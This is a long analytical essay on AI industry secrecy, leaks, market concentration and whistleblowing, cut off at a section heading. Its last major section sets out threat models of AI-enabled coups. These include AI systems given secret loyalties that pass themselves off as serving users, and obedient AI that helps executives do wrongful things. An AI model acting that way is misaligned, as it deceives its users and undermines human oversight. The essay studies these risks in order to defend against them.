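This argument applies well to stolen training code. The code has many interdependent parts, and the leader has adapted it to its own chips, data and internal tools, so a thief without these may spend months getting it to work. The argument applies even better to chip designs, like those Ding took. But it doesn't apply to weights, because they are a finished product, and a copy of the file behaves exactly like the original.

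### What secrecy costs its owner

Large organisations usually keep secrets by dividing work into compartments and telling each person only what they need for their own part. This slows research because people repeat one another's mistakes, miss useful connections and sometimes don't know what their work is for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group doing calculations for the Manhattan Project had solved three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them that they were working on a bomb, they solved nine in three months. They had also found better ways of working by then, but Feynman thought their new enthusiasm made a big difference.

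A leader may accept a large slowdown if secrecy also keeps its rivals further behind. For example, a developer that has 30 private discoveries a year on top of 70 public ones, and keeps each secret for 12 months, is 30 ideas ahead, or about 3.6 months. If compartmentalizing its research doubled the life of a secret, the developer could make half as many private discoveries and still be 30 ideas ahead.

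| Effect of compartments on private research | Private discoveries a year | Lead in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compartments | 30 | 30 | 3.6 months |
| Research slows by a fifth | 24 | 48 | 6.1 months |
| Research slows by half | 15 | 30 | 4.2 months |

Even when its own research slows by half, the leader is no worse off relative to its rival. But total progress drops from 100 ideas a year to 85, which hurts everyone else. A company that cares mainly about staying ahead may therefore choose more secrecy than is good for the field.

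The economist Daniel Gross found similar drawbacks to secrecy in a study of American patents during the Second World War. The patent office put secrecy orders on about 11,000 applications, in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. The orders halted examination of the applications and barred inventors from disclosing their inventions. The office lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war. Gross compared affected and unaffected fields to estimate the effects of secrecy.

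The orders seem to have succeeded in keeping the technology out of public view. But companies shifted their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. Secrecy also held back commercial use of the inventions and reduced later inventions that built on them. The government imposed these orders on inventors who wanted patents, whereas an AI developer can choose what to hide and can use its own secrets in its products. In both cases, secrecy reduces later inventions because outsiders can't improve on a method they have never seen.

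Strict security can also drive away talented people. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations that he was a spy. He went on to build missiles for China. AI developers employ researchers from many countries, and a developer that screened out everyone with foreign ties would lose some of these researchers to competitors.

### The dilemma about security

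Better security keeps powerful models away from hostile governments and criminals, but it also keeps know-how away from everyone else. The case for security is clearest for weights. A developer can't recall stolen weights or an open model. But it can test an open model first and choose when to release it, and defenders get the model at the same time as attackers, whereas a secret theft gives it only to the attacker.

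Theft can also make rivals less willing to cooperate. The discovery in 1946 that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had spied for the Soviets may have reduced the chances of placing nuclear weapons under international control. Good security also makes it easier for developers to be cautious, because a developer gains little by pausing for safety tests if a thief is already using the same model.

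The main argument against stronger security is that it lengthens the leader's lead. If theft accounted for a quarter of the leak rate and perfect security stopped it, a lead of 3.6 months would grow to 4.8. That isn't a big change, because rivals would still hire staff, read papers and make the same discoveries themselves. Measures that interfere with those routes, such as strict limits on what staff may know or publish, could lengthen the lead a lot more.

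The cost of security can also concentrate a market. If protecting a frontier model properly cost $500 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 1 percent of it on security, while one with $1 billion would spend half. A law requiring everyone to meet the same standard might put the smaller company out of business, whether or not it reduced leaks.

Theft ended the American monopoly on the atomic bomb by giving the same weapon to a dictator, which makes it a poor model for keeping power out of a few hands. Some people do think theft is a useful check on power. Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist on the Manhattan Project, offered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1944, partly so that it wouldn't face nuclear blackmail after the war. In the 1990s he suggested that without a balance of power, the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China. He may have been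 right, but the bomb also helped make Stalin more willing to back a war. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 because he feared American intervention, then agreed in 1950, in part because he now had the bomb.

A leak's effect on competition depends as much on who receives it as on what leaks. When LLaMA's weights appeared online, anyone could use them. A government that steals weights in secret has strong reason to keep them for itself, so the theft leaves two small groups with access instead of one.

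The dilemma is less severe if developers treat weights and ideas differently. Guarding weights closely does little to slow the leader's nearest rivals, because they will soon have equally good models, and law-abiding companies couldn't sell a stolen one. It has the most effect on groups that could never have trained the model themselves. Restricting ideas slows competitors more, but more research is lost as a result. A reasonable policy would be to protect weights very strictly and restrict most methods less.

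This approach has two problems. First, some methods deserve the same protection as weights. A stolen method that greatly reduced the compute needed for training would weaken controls on chips, just as the plutonium design weakened the West's control of uranium. Second, strict protection also helps insiders who want to misuse a model keep it secure, and the secrecy that goes with it can shut out the people who should be supervising them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, worried a great deal about Congress discovering its budget. His security system largely kept the project hidden from politicians and the public, while Soviet spies, less than 0.1 percent of the staff, sent about 10,000 pages of technical material to Moscow.

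## What leaks do not transfer: chips, capital and customers

A leaked training method, like the stolen design of the atomic bomb, still leaves its recipient with a lot to build and pay for. Even if every developer's know-how became freely available, including its data recipes and records of failed experiments, a lack of chips, capital or customers might still keep others out and leave the market with only a few large companies.

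### How much of a model's quality comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of know-how from the effect of compute. They collected data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had the training compute and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. They then fitted this equation:

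log-odds of a right answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. The period effect measures progress shared across the field. The developer effect measures how much more one company consistently gets out of the same compute, which is the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to a single model.

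Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the power of the result converts the effect into an equivalent multiple of compute. The period effect for models released from July 2024 onwards is 0.69, so a developer working before October 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

At the frontier, compute matters far more than that. The best model in the early data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent, and the best in the late data, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent, a gain of about 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two developers 0.3. The remainder was -1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute. Mertens and her colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute, and summarise this as 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance.

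Their equation gives a rough estimate of how much free know-how would help a small company. A rival with a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute and methods 7.5 times less efficient would score about 36 percent. Getting GPT-4.5's methods for free would raise that to about 53 percent, compared with 85 percent for GPT-4.5.

Know-how matters more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period. Shared progress and company techniques contributed about equally to the fall. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the differences in scores.

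The study's most striking figure, that some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others, compares Nvidia and Microsoft with a group of small developers, not with other leading companies. The study estimates that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as the small developers, but the rough 95 percent range runs from a fifth as efficient to about 550 times as efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are close to OpenAI's and just as uncertain, so the study can't show whether any of the three has a valuable secret that the others lack.

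The developer effect also includes more than secrets. A company that distils a stronger model will look very efficient because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train that stronger model, so some of the measured "secret sauce" may be another developer's know-how.

The frontier result also has problems. GPT-4 had been the leading model since March 2023, but the comparison starts from Llama 2, which most outsiders think used far less compute. That inflates the growth in compute at the top, which the study puts at nearly 5,000-fold. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute either, so the study uses an outsider's estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, the contribution of compute drops from 2.9 to about 2.1, but it is still the largest. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any models whose compute figures came from this source, and compute remained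 the main driver.

The data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models such as o1, which owed much of their improvement to a new method. Adding ten excluded reasoning models made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, although scale still mattered most. A multiple-choice exam may also fail to measure how well models do the programming and long tasks that customers now pay for. Running a training job on 100,000 chips takes skill that a company with 1,000 chips has never needed, but the equation counts the results of that skill as an effect of compute.

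### How many developers the market can support

Even if know-how were free, each developer would have to earn back the cost of its chips and training runs. A simple model from industrial economics shows how this limits the number of competitors. Suppose buyers spend S a year in total and n equal firms share the market, so that each sells S/n. More competitors also mean thinner margins. In this model each firm keeps a fraction 1/n of its sales after paying its running costs, so it earns

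S / n²

If developing a model costs each firm F a year, firms will keep entering until these earnings just cover F, which happens when n is near √(S/F).

With S at $100 billion and F at $10 billion, the market supports three firms. Each earns $11.1 billion, enough to cover its fixed cost, but with a fourth firm each would earn $6.25 billion and lose money. If free know-how cuts F in half, the fourth firm can survive. The HHI then drops from 3,333 to 2,500, well above the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market, and prices fall by about 11 percent. Getting below the threshold would take six firms, and F would have to fall 72 percent from $10 billion to support them.

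Whether free know-how could cut costs that much depends on what developers spend their money on. They use many of their chips for experiments, so a company that already knew the results could save on compute as well as on researchers. But it would still have to pay for the final training run, and for new ones as its models went out of date.

Free know-how could also make competition harsher. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur point to the Bertrand paradox, in which firms that sell the same product and compete on price push the price down to the cost of making one more unit, so none of them earns back its fixed costs. They think selling access to models comes unusually close to this because the leading models are similar and customers can easily switch.

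If all developers had the same know-how, their models would become even more alike. Suppose this pushed the four firms' margins down from 25 percent to 15. Each would earn $3.75 billion, less than the reduced fixed cost of $5 billion, and one would have to leave. The market would return to three firms, though customers would pay less.

### When a bigger market doesn't bring more competitors

F depends on the size of the market in industries where firms can spend more to make a product better, or to make it seem better. The economist John Sutton used this to explain why many industries don't become more competitive as they grow. If F were fixed, as we have assumed so far, AI would become more competitive as it grew. If F stayed at $10 billion while spending grew to $1 trillion, for example, ten firms could survive.

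An improvement that wins an extra 1 percent of customers brings in $1 billion of sales in a $100 billion market and $10 billion in a $1 trillion market. Firms in the larger market can therefore justify spending about ten times as much on the same improvement. A firm that refuses to keep up loses customers to rivals that spend more.

| Annual spending by buyers | Fixed cost per firm | Number of firms | HHI |
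|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 3 | 3,333 |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | 4 | 2,500 |
| $100 billion | $2.5 billion | 6 | 1,667 |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | 10 | 1,000 |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 3 | 3,333 |

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, Sutton (2007) tested the idea on twenty food and drink markets in each of six countries. Where advertising does little for a firm, as in salt and sugar, larger markets could become much less concentrated. In heavily advertised markets such as breakfast cereals and soft drinks, a few firms kept large shares even where the market was big. A rival to Coca-Cola faces bigger obstacles than not having its recipe.

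Research can play the same role as advertising. *The Biotechnology Sector*, which considers Sutton's approach for genetically modified crops, warns against drawing conclusions from a simple correlation between research spending and concentration. In Sutton's theory, competition over quality drives both, so heavy research spending isn't just a result of monopolists being able to afford it.

AI looks a lot like one of Sutton's escalating industries. The compute behind the best models has grown enormously, and the five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Customers have also favored the company with the best model, at least for difficult work.

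In that case, free know-how might not allow even one more firm to enter. Each of the three developers in the example would save $5 billion and could spend it on more chips. If one did, the others would have to do the same, and F would return to $10 billion. Customers would get better models from the same three companies.

The escalation would stop if more spending no longer produced improvements that customers would pay for. The market could then grow while the cost of a competitive model stayed about the same, and more companies could enter. Mertens and colleagues note that compute growth may slow, and that frontier progress would then have to come mainly from better methods. Leaks of those methods would matter more in that case.

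### Who profits when ideas are free

In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that if an idea is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the other things needed to sell it, especially if those things are scarce. He called these things complementary assets and used them to explain why the inventors of new products often make less money than the firms that copy them.

His best-known example is the British company EMI, which introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. American hospitals needed training and repairs, which EMI had little experience providing. General Electric already sold X-ray equipment to hospitals and had the staff to maintain it. EMI's idea spread, and much of the profit went to General Electric, which was already a large company. EMI left the scanner business within about eight years.

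By the same reasoning, free know-how in AI would benefit chip makers, cloud companies and firms that already have millions of business customers. The chip and cloud markets are concentrated. The OECD cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud computing market. If know-how were free and more companies tried to train large models, they would bid for chips from mostly the same suppliers, and some of what they saved on research would go to Nvidia.

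Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among AI developers but think the industry's economics favour concentration in the long run. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers. It can also sell the same general model to programmers, lawyers and hospitals. A specialist that needed an equally expensive model to serve only one of those groups would have to recover the cost from far fewer customers.

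Korinek and Vipra also worry about the market tipping, meaning that a small lead reinforces itself until one firm has nearly the whole market. For example, a developer with more users may get more data about where its model fails. A company that owns several layers of the business, such as chips, cloud services and models, could also favour its own products. Leaked methods wouldn't change who owns the data centres or whose software offices already use.

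The market up to 2026 has been more competitive than this might suggest. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number whose models offered the best quality at some price rose from 2 to 8 over about three years, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. The spread of know-how, including through open models, probably contributed. But many of the 47 developers don't compete for the most demanding customers, and the OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic.

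### Why customers pay more for closed models

If customers always bought the cheapest model that was good enough, they would quickly switch from closed models to open ones. A leaked 2023 Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI" predicted something like this. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tested the prediction with data from OpenRouter, which sells software developers access to many companies' models.

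Closed models processed 80 percent of the text on OpenRouter and took more than 95 percent of the revenue, though they cost six times as much as open models on average. Open models started about 10 percent behind on benchmarks and usually caught up within three to six months. Some customers used a closed model even though an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue estimate that if all such customers had switched, buyers across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025.

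That estimate extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handles just under 1 percent of the market, and relies on benchmarks that leave out reliability, speed and legal protection. Open models also do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some customers who seemed to be overpaying may have been getting a better model. Nagle and Yue list other possible reasons, including the cost of switching, trust in a brand and reluctance to use foreign models, but they can't separate these with their data.

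Switching models seems easy on OpenRouter itself. Tunguz (2025), an investor who analysed the company's usage report, says that most models lost 60 to 70 percent of their users within a month. But many of those users were probably just trying a model, and some may have moved to another one from the same company. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also used data from Microsoft's cloud service and found that a growing share of firms used several models, but that most did the bulk of their work on one. They think this reflects experimentation more than a lasting preference for several suppliers.

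Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of similar intelligence. Yet open models' share of the text processed stayed below 30 percent. The blogger whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, takes this as a sign that buyers care about far more than intelligence.

These usage figures are already out of date. According to Tunguz, open models handled 69.1 percent of the text on OpenRouter by June 2026, with use jumping after each group of new releases. That is a large change in well under a year, and Vercel saw a similar rise. Customers evidently will switch to open models for much of their work.

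Customers may have moved much less of their spending than of their usage to open models. If closed models, with 30.9 percent of the text, still cost six times as much as open ones, they would account for 73 percent of the spending. That is only a rough guess because prices have changed since 2025, but it would explain how open models can be so popular while a few closed developers earn most of the revenue.

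### Keeping customers and cutting them off

Narayanan and Kapur expect developers to protect their profits by selling more than access to a model. After a year of using an AI product, a company may have stored its documents in it, built routines around it and trained staff to use it. A rival can't match that on the first day, even with an identical model. Microsoft and Google can also include AI in office software that their customers already pay for, which makes it hard for a company that sells AI separately to compete on price.

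The most extreme case is an AI agent that works alongside every team in a company and remembers how each one does its job. Narayanan and Kapur compare it to an employee the company can't fire. Know-how about training models wouldn't give a competitor access to that memory. But these are mostly predictions, and Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge that large customers may insist on being able to take their data elsewhere.

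Developers can also decide who can build on their models. After SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular programming tool, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, with a proposed cutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason, since SpaceX also owns its rival xAI.

Cursor already had customers and knew how to build a good programming tool, but some of its models came from a supplier that could refuse to serve it. It could still turn to xAI, other closed developers willing to serve it, or open models. A refusal would harm a company much more if its product needed an ability that only one developer had. The OECD warns that developers could shut out competitors by giving only selected companies their most capable models. Publishing the methods behind those models would help only the excluded companies that could afford to train their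 own.

### Evidence that the spread of knowledge matters

Research on the wider American economy gives know-how a much larger role. Since about 1980, the biggest firms have gained market share, profits have risen and fewer new firms have started. Akcigit and Ates (2023) built a mathematical model of the economy to find out why. In the model, a leader and a follower compete in each industry, and the follower can catch up by learning from the leader.

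According to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, the researchers set the model to resemble the economy of 1980 and then changed four things: corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of starting a firm and the speed at which knowledge spreads from leaders to followers. Slower spread of knowledge explained at least half of each trend they considered, and more than 70 percent of most of them. The other three changes rarely explained more than 10 percent.

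In this model, protecting a leader from imitation preserves its lead but also reduces research by both developers. Once the gap is wide, the follower has little hope of catching up and puts less effort into research, so the leader has less to fear and slows down too. Leaks keep the two close enough for both to keep trying, an effect that the entry model above leaves out.

Akcigit and Ates suspect that large firms' use of patents is partly responsible. The largest 1 percent of firms produced 35 percent of patents in 1980 and 60 percent by the 2010s. They also bought 65 percent of the patents that other firms sold, up from 30 percent. Some may have bought patents only to stop others from using them.

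These results seriously challenge the view that know-how hardly affects concentration. But the comparison covers only four possible causes and leaves out the escalating race to spend on quality that Sutton described. The model also describes the average American industry, where a follower that learns a better method can often put it into practice at a reasonable cost. *Mind the Knowledge Gap!*, a later simulation, found that markets became highly concentrated only if slower spread of knowledge made it harder both to imitate technology and to adopt better equipment.

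The 1956 settlement of an antitrust case against the Bell System is more direct evidence, because it released a large amount of technology all at once. Bell ran most of America's telephone network, made more than 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment and owned Bell Labs, where researchers had invented the transistor. The government sued in 1949 to break the company up, but settled when Bell agreed to license all its existing patents for free and to stay out of other industries. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents in force.

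Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured the effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. Over the next five years these citations rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, and those by large, old companies by only about 6 percent. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, thought the case had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to get started.

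But innovation didn't increase in telephone equipment, the market the government had wanted to open. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use Bell's patents for free and still have almost nobody to sell to. Newcomers did well in other industries, where Bell controlled neither the customers nor the sales channels.

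Free patents also differ from leaked secrets. Anyone could already read Bell's patents, so the settlement only removed a legal barrier, whereas a leak gives a company new knowledge that it may not be allowed to use. Still, the Bell case suggests that free know-how in AI would help newcomers most in markets that the current developers don't control. Hospitals, factories and schools might get many new suppliers of specialised AI even if the same few companies kept training the largest models.

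### When know-how is the bottleneck

The same leaked method can therefore transform one company's prospects and hardly affect another's. Suppose the leading developer has $10 billion worth of chips. A large technology company has as many, but its methods are a fifth as efficient, so it gets the results the leader could get with $2 billion worth. A start-up with equally inefficient methods has $100 million worth of chips, so it gets the results the leader could get with $20 million worth.

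Now the leader's methods leak in full, and both companies become five times as efficient. The large company, which lacked only know-how, draws level with the leader. The start-up is still short of compute, so it can do only as much as the leader could with $100 million, or 1 percent of what the leader has.

Leaks, like hiring, can therefore keep the top developers close together without adding many new ones. Chinese developers with good engineers but limited access to advanced chips fall between the two companies in this example. A more efficient method helps them a great deal, but American companies can use the same method on more hardware.

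Know-how can replace compute when the performance target is fixed. A company that only wants to match last year's performance can use better methods and far fewer chips, or download an open model. Whether leaks make the market less concentrated therefore depends on how many customers are satisfied with last year's performance. For routine work such as sorting emails, many already seem to be, and dozens of companies can compete to serve them. For difficult programming or research, a slightly better model may save a customer much more than it costs, and those customers will keep paying for the best one available.

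The AI market may therefore split in two. According to Narayanan and Kapur, Lambert expects customers at the frontier of knowledge work to pay high prices for the leading laboratories' products while everyone else uses open models. If he is right, know-how will keep lowering the price of ordinary AI, but the number of companies selling the most capable systems will still depend on how many can afford the chips.

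## Whether whistleblowers and disclosure can stop a small group

Even in a close race, a few people inside one AI company could use an unreleased model to take power before any rival caught up, unless someone found out and stepped in. For a whistleblower to stop them, an insider must know about the plan, recognise the danger and tell somebody outside the company. That person must believe the insider, and somebody with enough authority must act in time.

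A warning can fail at any of these five points. If each had an 80 percent chance of going right once the earlier ones had, the warning would work 33 percent of the time. A law that made every such insider speak out would raise this to only 41 percent.

### The chance that someone speaks

Suppose N insiders know about a plan, each has the same yearly probability p of exposing it, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them exposes it within t years is

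1 − exp(−pNt)

where exp means the number e raised to the power in brackets. The table assumes that p is 1 percent, which is an invented figure.

| Insiders who know | Exposed within six weeks | Within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 5% | 22% |
| 50 | 6% | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 44% | 99% | almost 100% |

Telling 5 people instead of 50 protects a secret as much as making each person ten times less likely to talk. Acting quickly also protects it. If 50 people know about a six-week plan, each would need about a 12 percent chance per year of disclosing it for the public to have an even chance of hearing about it in time.

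### What past scandals suggest

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three real scandals. He wanted to show that a conspiracy big enough to fake the Moon landings would have come out long ago. His formula is

1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

For small groups, the part in square brackets is almost exactly pN, so the formula gives the same answers as the one above.

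Grimes used three exposed scandals to estimate p, the chance that any one person in on a secret will expose it in a given year. The first is PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency (NSA), which the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. In the second, the US Public Health Service left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, without penicillin for syphilis so that it could go on studying them. The third is the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, which gives a lower limit for p.

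| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years before exposure | Yearly chance per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 245,000 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Even with the highest of these estimates, 50 insiders have only a 1.2 percent chance of exposure in a year. With the lowest, more than 1,200 people could keep a secret for ten years with less than a 5 percent chance of exposure. The study therefore implies that small conspiracies usually stay secret, although newspapers reported it as proof that conspiracies get exposed. Grimes thought that conspiracies stay secret mainly because few people know about them.

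These estimates are very rough. Grimes deliberately counted too many people, including everyone who worked at the NSA. Robbins (2017) objects in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that only hundreds or even tens of NSA workers may have known about PRISM. If 30 did, the yearly chance of a leak per person rises to 1 in 245, or 0.4 percent, which isn't far from the 1 percent in the first table.

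Another problem biases the estimates in the opposite direction. All three secrets came out, and Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets that were kept. Including them would lower p. Nobody knows which error is larger, so the true figure for an AI company could be well above or below 1 percent.

Robbins also found a mathematical mistake in Grimes's curves, which show the total chance of exposure falling as members of a conspiracy die, even though an exposed secret stays exposed. The mistake makes no difference when the number of insiders stays constant. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) avoids it by using a version that adds up the risk over time.

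Hagen cites another critic, the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that none of the people who exposed these scandals had taken part in the wrongdoing. They came across it while working for or near the institution. In an AI company, then, N should include people who might stumble on a plan, such as a security engineer who notices a large computing job that nobody can explain.

The assumption that insiders decide independently may matter more than any of this. People who share a boss, own shares in the same company and believe in the same mission will often make the same choice. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the atmosphere at a company lets people speak up, in which case each of 50 insiders has a 10 percent yearly chance of doing so, and that otherwise nobody talks. Each insider's overall chance of speaking up is then 1 percent a year. If they decided independently, the chance of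 exposure within a year would be 39 percent, but in this example it is 10 percent. A leader who picks loyal people for a secret project makes this problem worse.

### When AI systems replace the insiders

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove an old limit on power, the need for many people's cooperation. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or reveal it. AI systems able to do all these jobs could be loyal to a single person. If training a new model takes 200 engineers today but later takes only five executives and an AI workforce, the chance that someone exposes a misuse of it within a year falls from 86 to 5 percent, again assuming that each person's chance of exposing it (p) is 1 percent.

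Companies could build such obedient systems without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any lawful instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers win the argument by saying this would hurt productivity. The system later helps executives do things that are legal but wrong. Designers of military robots face a similar choice, since they must decide whether the robots should put the law or the head of state first. The robots wouldn't have to replace a whole army to make a coup possible, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

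An AI system might also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its users while working for someone else. Giving a major model a secret loyalty would currently take a lot of technical work, so colleagues would probably notice. But if AI systems did the work, a chief executive could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successor, and an army might eventually buy one of these systems. Outside auditors might miss the secret loyalty if the company had better AI than they did or didn't let them examine the training data.

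Exclusive access is the most immediate of these dangers because it can arise before any government or army adopts AI. Companies have good reasons to keep a model that is expert at hacking or weapons design from the public, and perhaps from most of their own staff. But chief executives can demand access for themselves, and heads of state can demand it on national security grounds. They could use the model to find weaknesses in military computers, design weapons or plan a political campaign while few other people knew what it could do.

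Forethought also expected the number of frontier developers to shrink as costs rose. The number hadn't shrunk by late 2026, but competition between companies doesn't limit who inside each company can use its best unreleased model.

The argument depends on AI that is far more capable than today's. Most of the military scenarios also depend on governments handing a lot of work over to it, and many people would have a chance to notice and object as that happened. AI systems might also report plots, and Forethought suggests setting them up to alert independent people whenever someone asks for help with a coup.

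AI informants would be less useful than one might expect from their number. A thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, so they are closer to one insider than to a thousand, and anyone who can alter the model could stop them all from reporting. They would also raise false alarms. If a model wrongly reported one conversation in 10 million and handled a billion a day, investigators would receive 100 false reports daily and might start to ignore the model's reports.

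### Keeping enough people informed

Most of Forethought's remedies are meant to prevent any small group from acting unobserved. Developers would write rules against their models helping with coups, train the models to follow them, and let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. Several people would review all the code used in development. Different teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work.

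Developers could also take a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training. This is a short code calculated from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. If several independent people keep copies of the fingerprint, an executive can't tamper with the model without risking discovery. But the fingerprint wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty that someone inserted during training.

Dividing work among teams prevents any one team from inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system alone, but each team may see too little to recognise that something is wrong. Compartmentalisation in the Manhattan Project had the same effect. At least some people with no stake in the project need to see all of it.

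Adding outside observers can raise the chance of exposure more than adding employees. Suppose five insiders each have a 1 percent chance per year of speaking out, which gives about a 5 percent chance of exposure within a year. If ten auditors and legislators from different parties can also see how the company uses its model, and each has a 20 percent chance of speaking out, the chance of exposure rises to about 90 percent. This assumes that the outsiders would recognise misuse, which is doubtful unless some of them are experts.

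Forethought also wants companies to share access to powerful models, so that no single group has them to itself. Most abilities could go to the public. Hacking tools would go first to people who protect important systems, and several government bodies would oversee military research. This balances the risk of helping terrorists by giving everyone a model that can design weapons against the risk of helping a dictator by giving it to one person. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and those suppliers would have to use models from different developers. Otherwise, a secret loyalty in one developer's model could spread to all of them.

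Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. It puts more hope in contracts and government oversight, which neither side can remove alone. These are less reliable if the company's leaders and the government are working together.

Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, has argued that developing highly advanced AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. A small team would judge the safety of its own work, without the many outside researchers who might catch its mistakes. A few executives and officials would also make decisions for everyone else, who wouldn't know those decisions were being made.

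Two objections to disclosure are better reasons for hiding methods, or for a short delay, than for hiding the existence of a powerful system. The first is that publicity can speed up a race, because it shows rivals what is possible and may prompt a hostile government to put more money into its own project. The second is that secrecy can give defenders time to prepare, as it did for Anthropic's partners with Mythos Preview.

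### Who exposes wrongdoing

Evidence on who reports misconduct comes mainly from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. An earlier version of the paper, from 2007, found that employees revealed 19 percent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 percent, the media 14 percent and auditors 14 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, revealed only 6 percent.

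Employees were important, but other people and organizations exposed about four out of five frauds. Like Grimes's sample, this one includes only secrets that came out. Outsiders may also find accounting fraud easier to detect than misuse of an AI model. A listed company has to publish accounts, and a journalist or investor can spot figures that don't make sense. No comparable document shows what a company does each day with an unreleased model, so insiders probably matter more in AI.

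Speaking out can badly damage a whistleblower's career. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, cites research by Tanya Marcum and Jacob Young in which 69 percent of whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 64 percent said that employers in their field had blacklisted them. These figures may exaggerate the average risk, because someone whose employer quietly fixed a problem may not think of themselves as a whistleblower.

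Financial rewards seem to encourage whistleblowing. Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government affected whether people came forward, without increasing frivolous lawsuits. Concern for reputation was generally a weak motive, except among journalists.

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, looked at whether rewards also discourage fraud. In 2011 the SEC began paying people whose information led to penalties of more than $1 million. People could already earn similar rewards for reporting some companies, because state pension funds had invested in them and the states paid for reports of fraud. Berger and Lee compared these companies with the rest, for which rewards were new.

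In *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of this research, Lee reports that the estimated probability of fraud fell markedly at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards. The earlier Sarbanes-Oxley Act had banned retaliation against people who reported financial fraud but offered them no money. Lee suggests that protection alone may not have been enough to make employees risk their careers.

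Whistleblower rewards would be hard to copy in AI. They usually come out of the penalty a company pays for breaking the law, but a dangerous AI project may be legal. A government could pay from its own budget instead, though officials would have to put a value on warnings about disasters that never happened. Many AI employees also own shares in their company, so a warning that damaged it could cost them far more than their salary.

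### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

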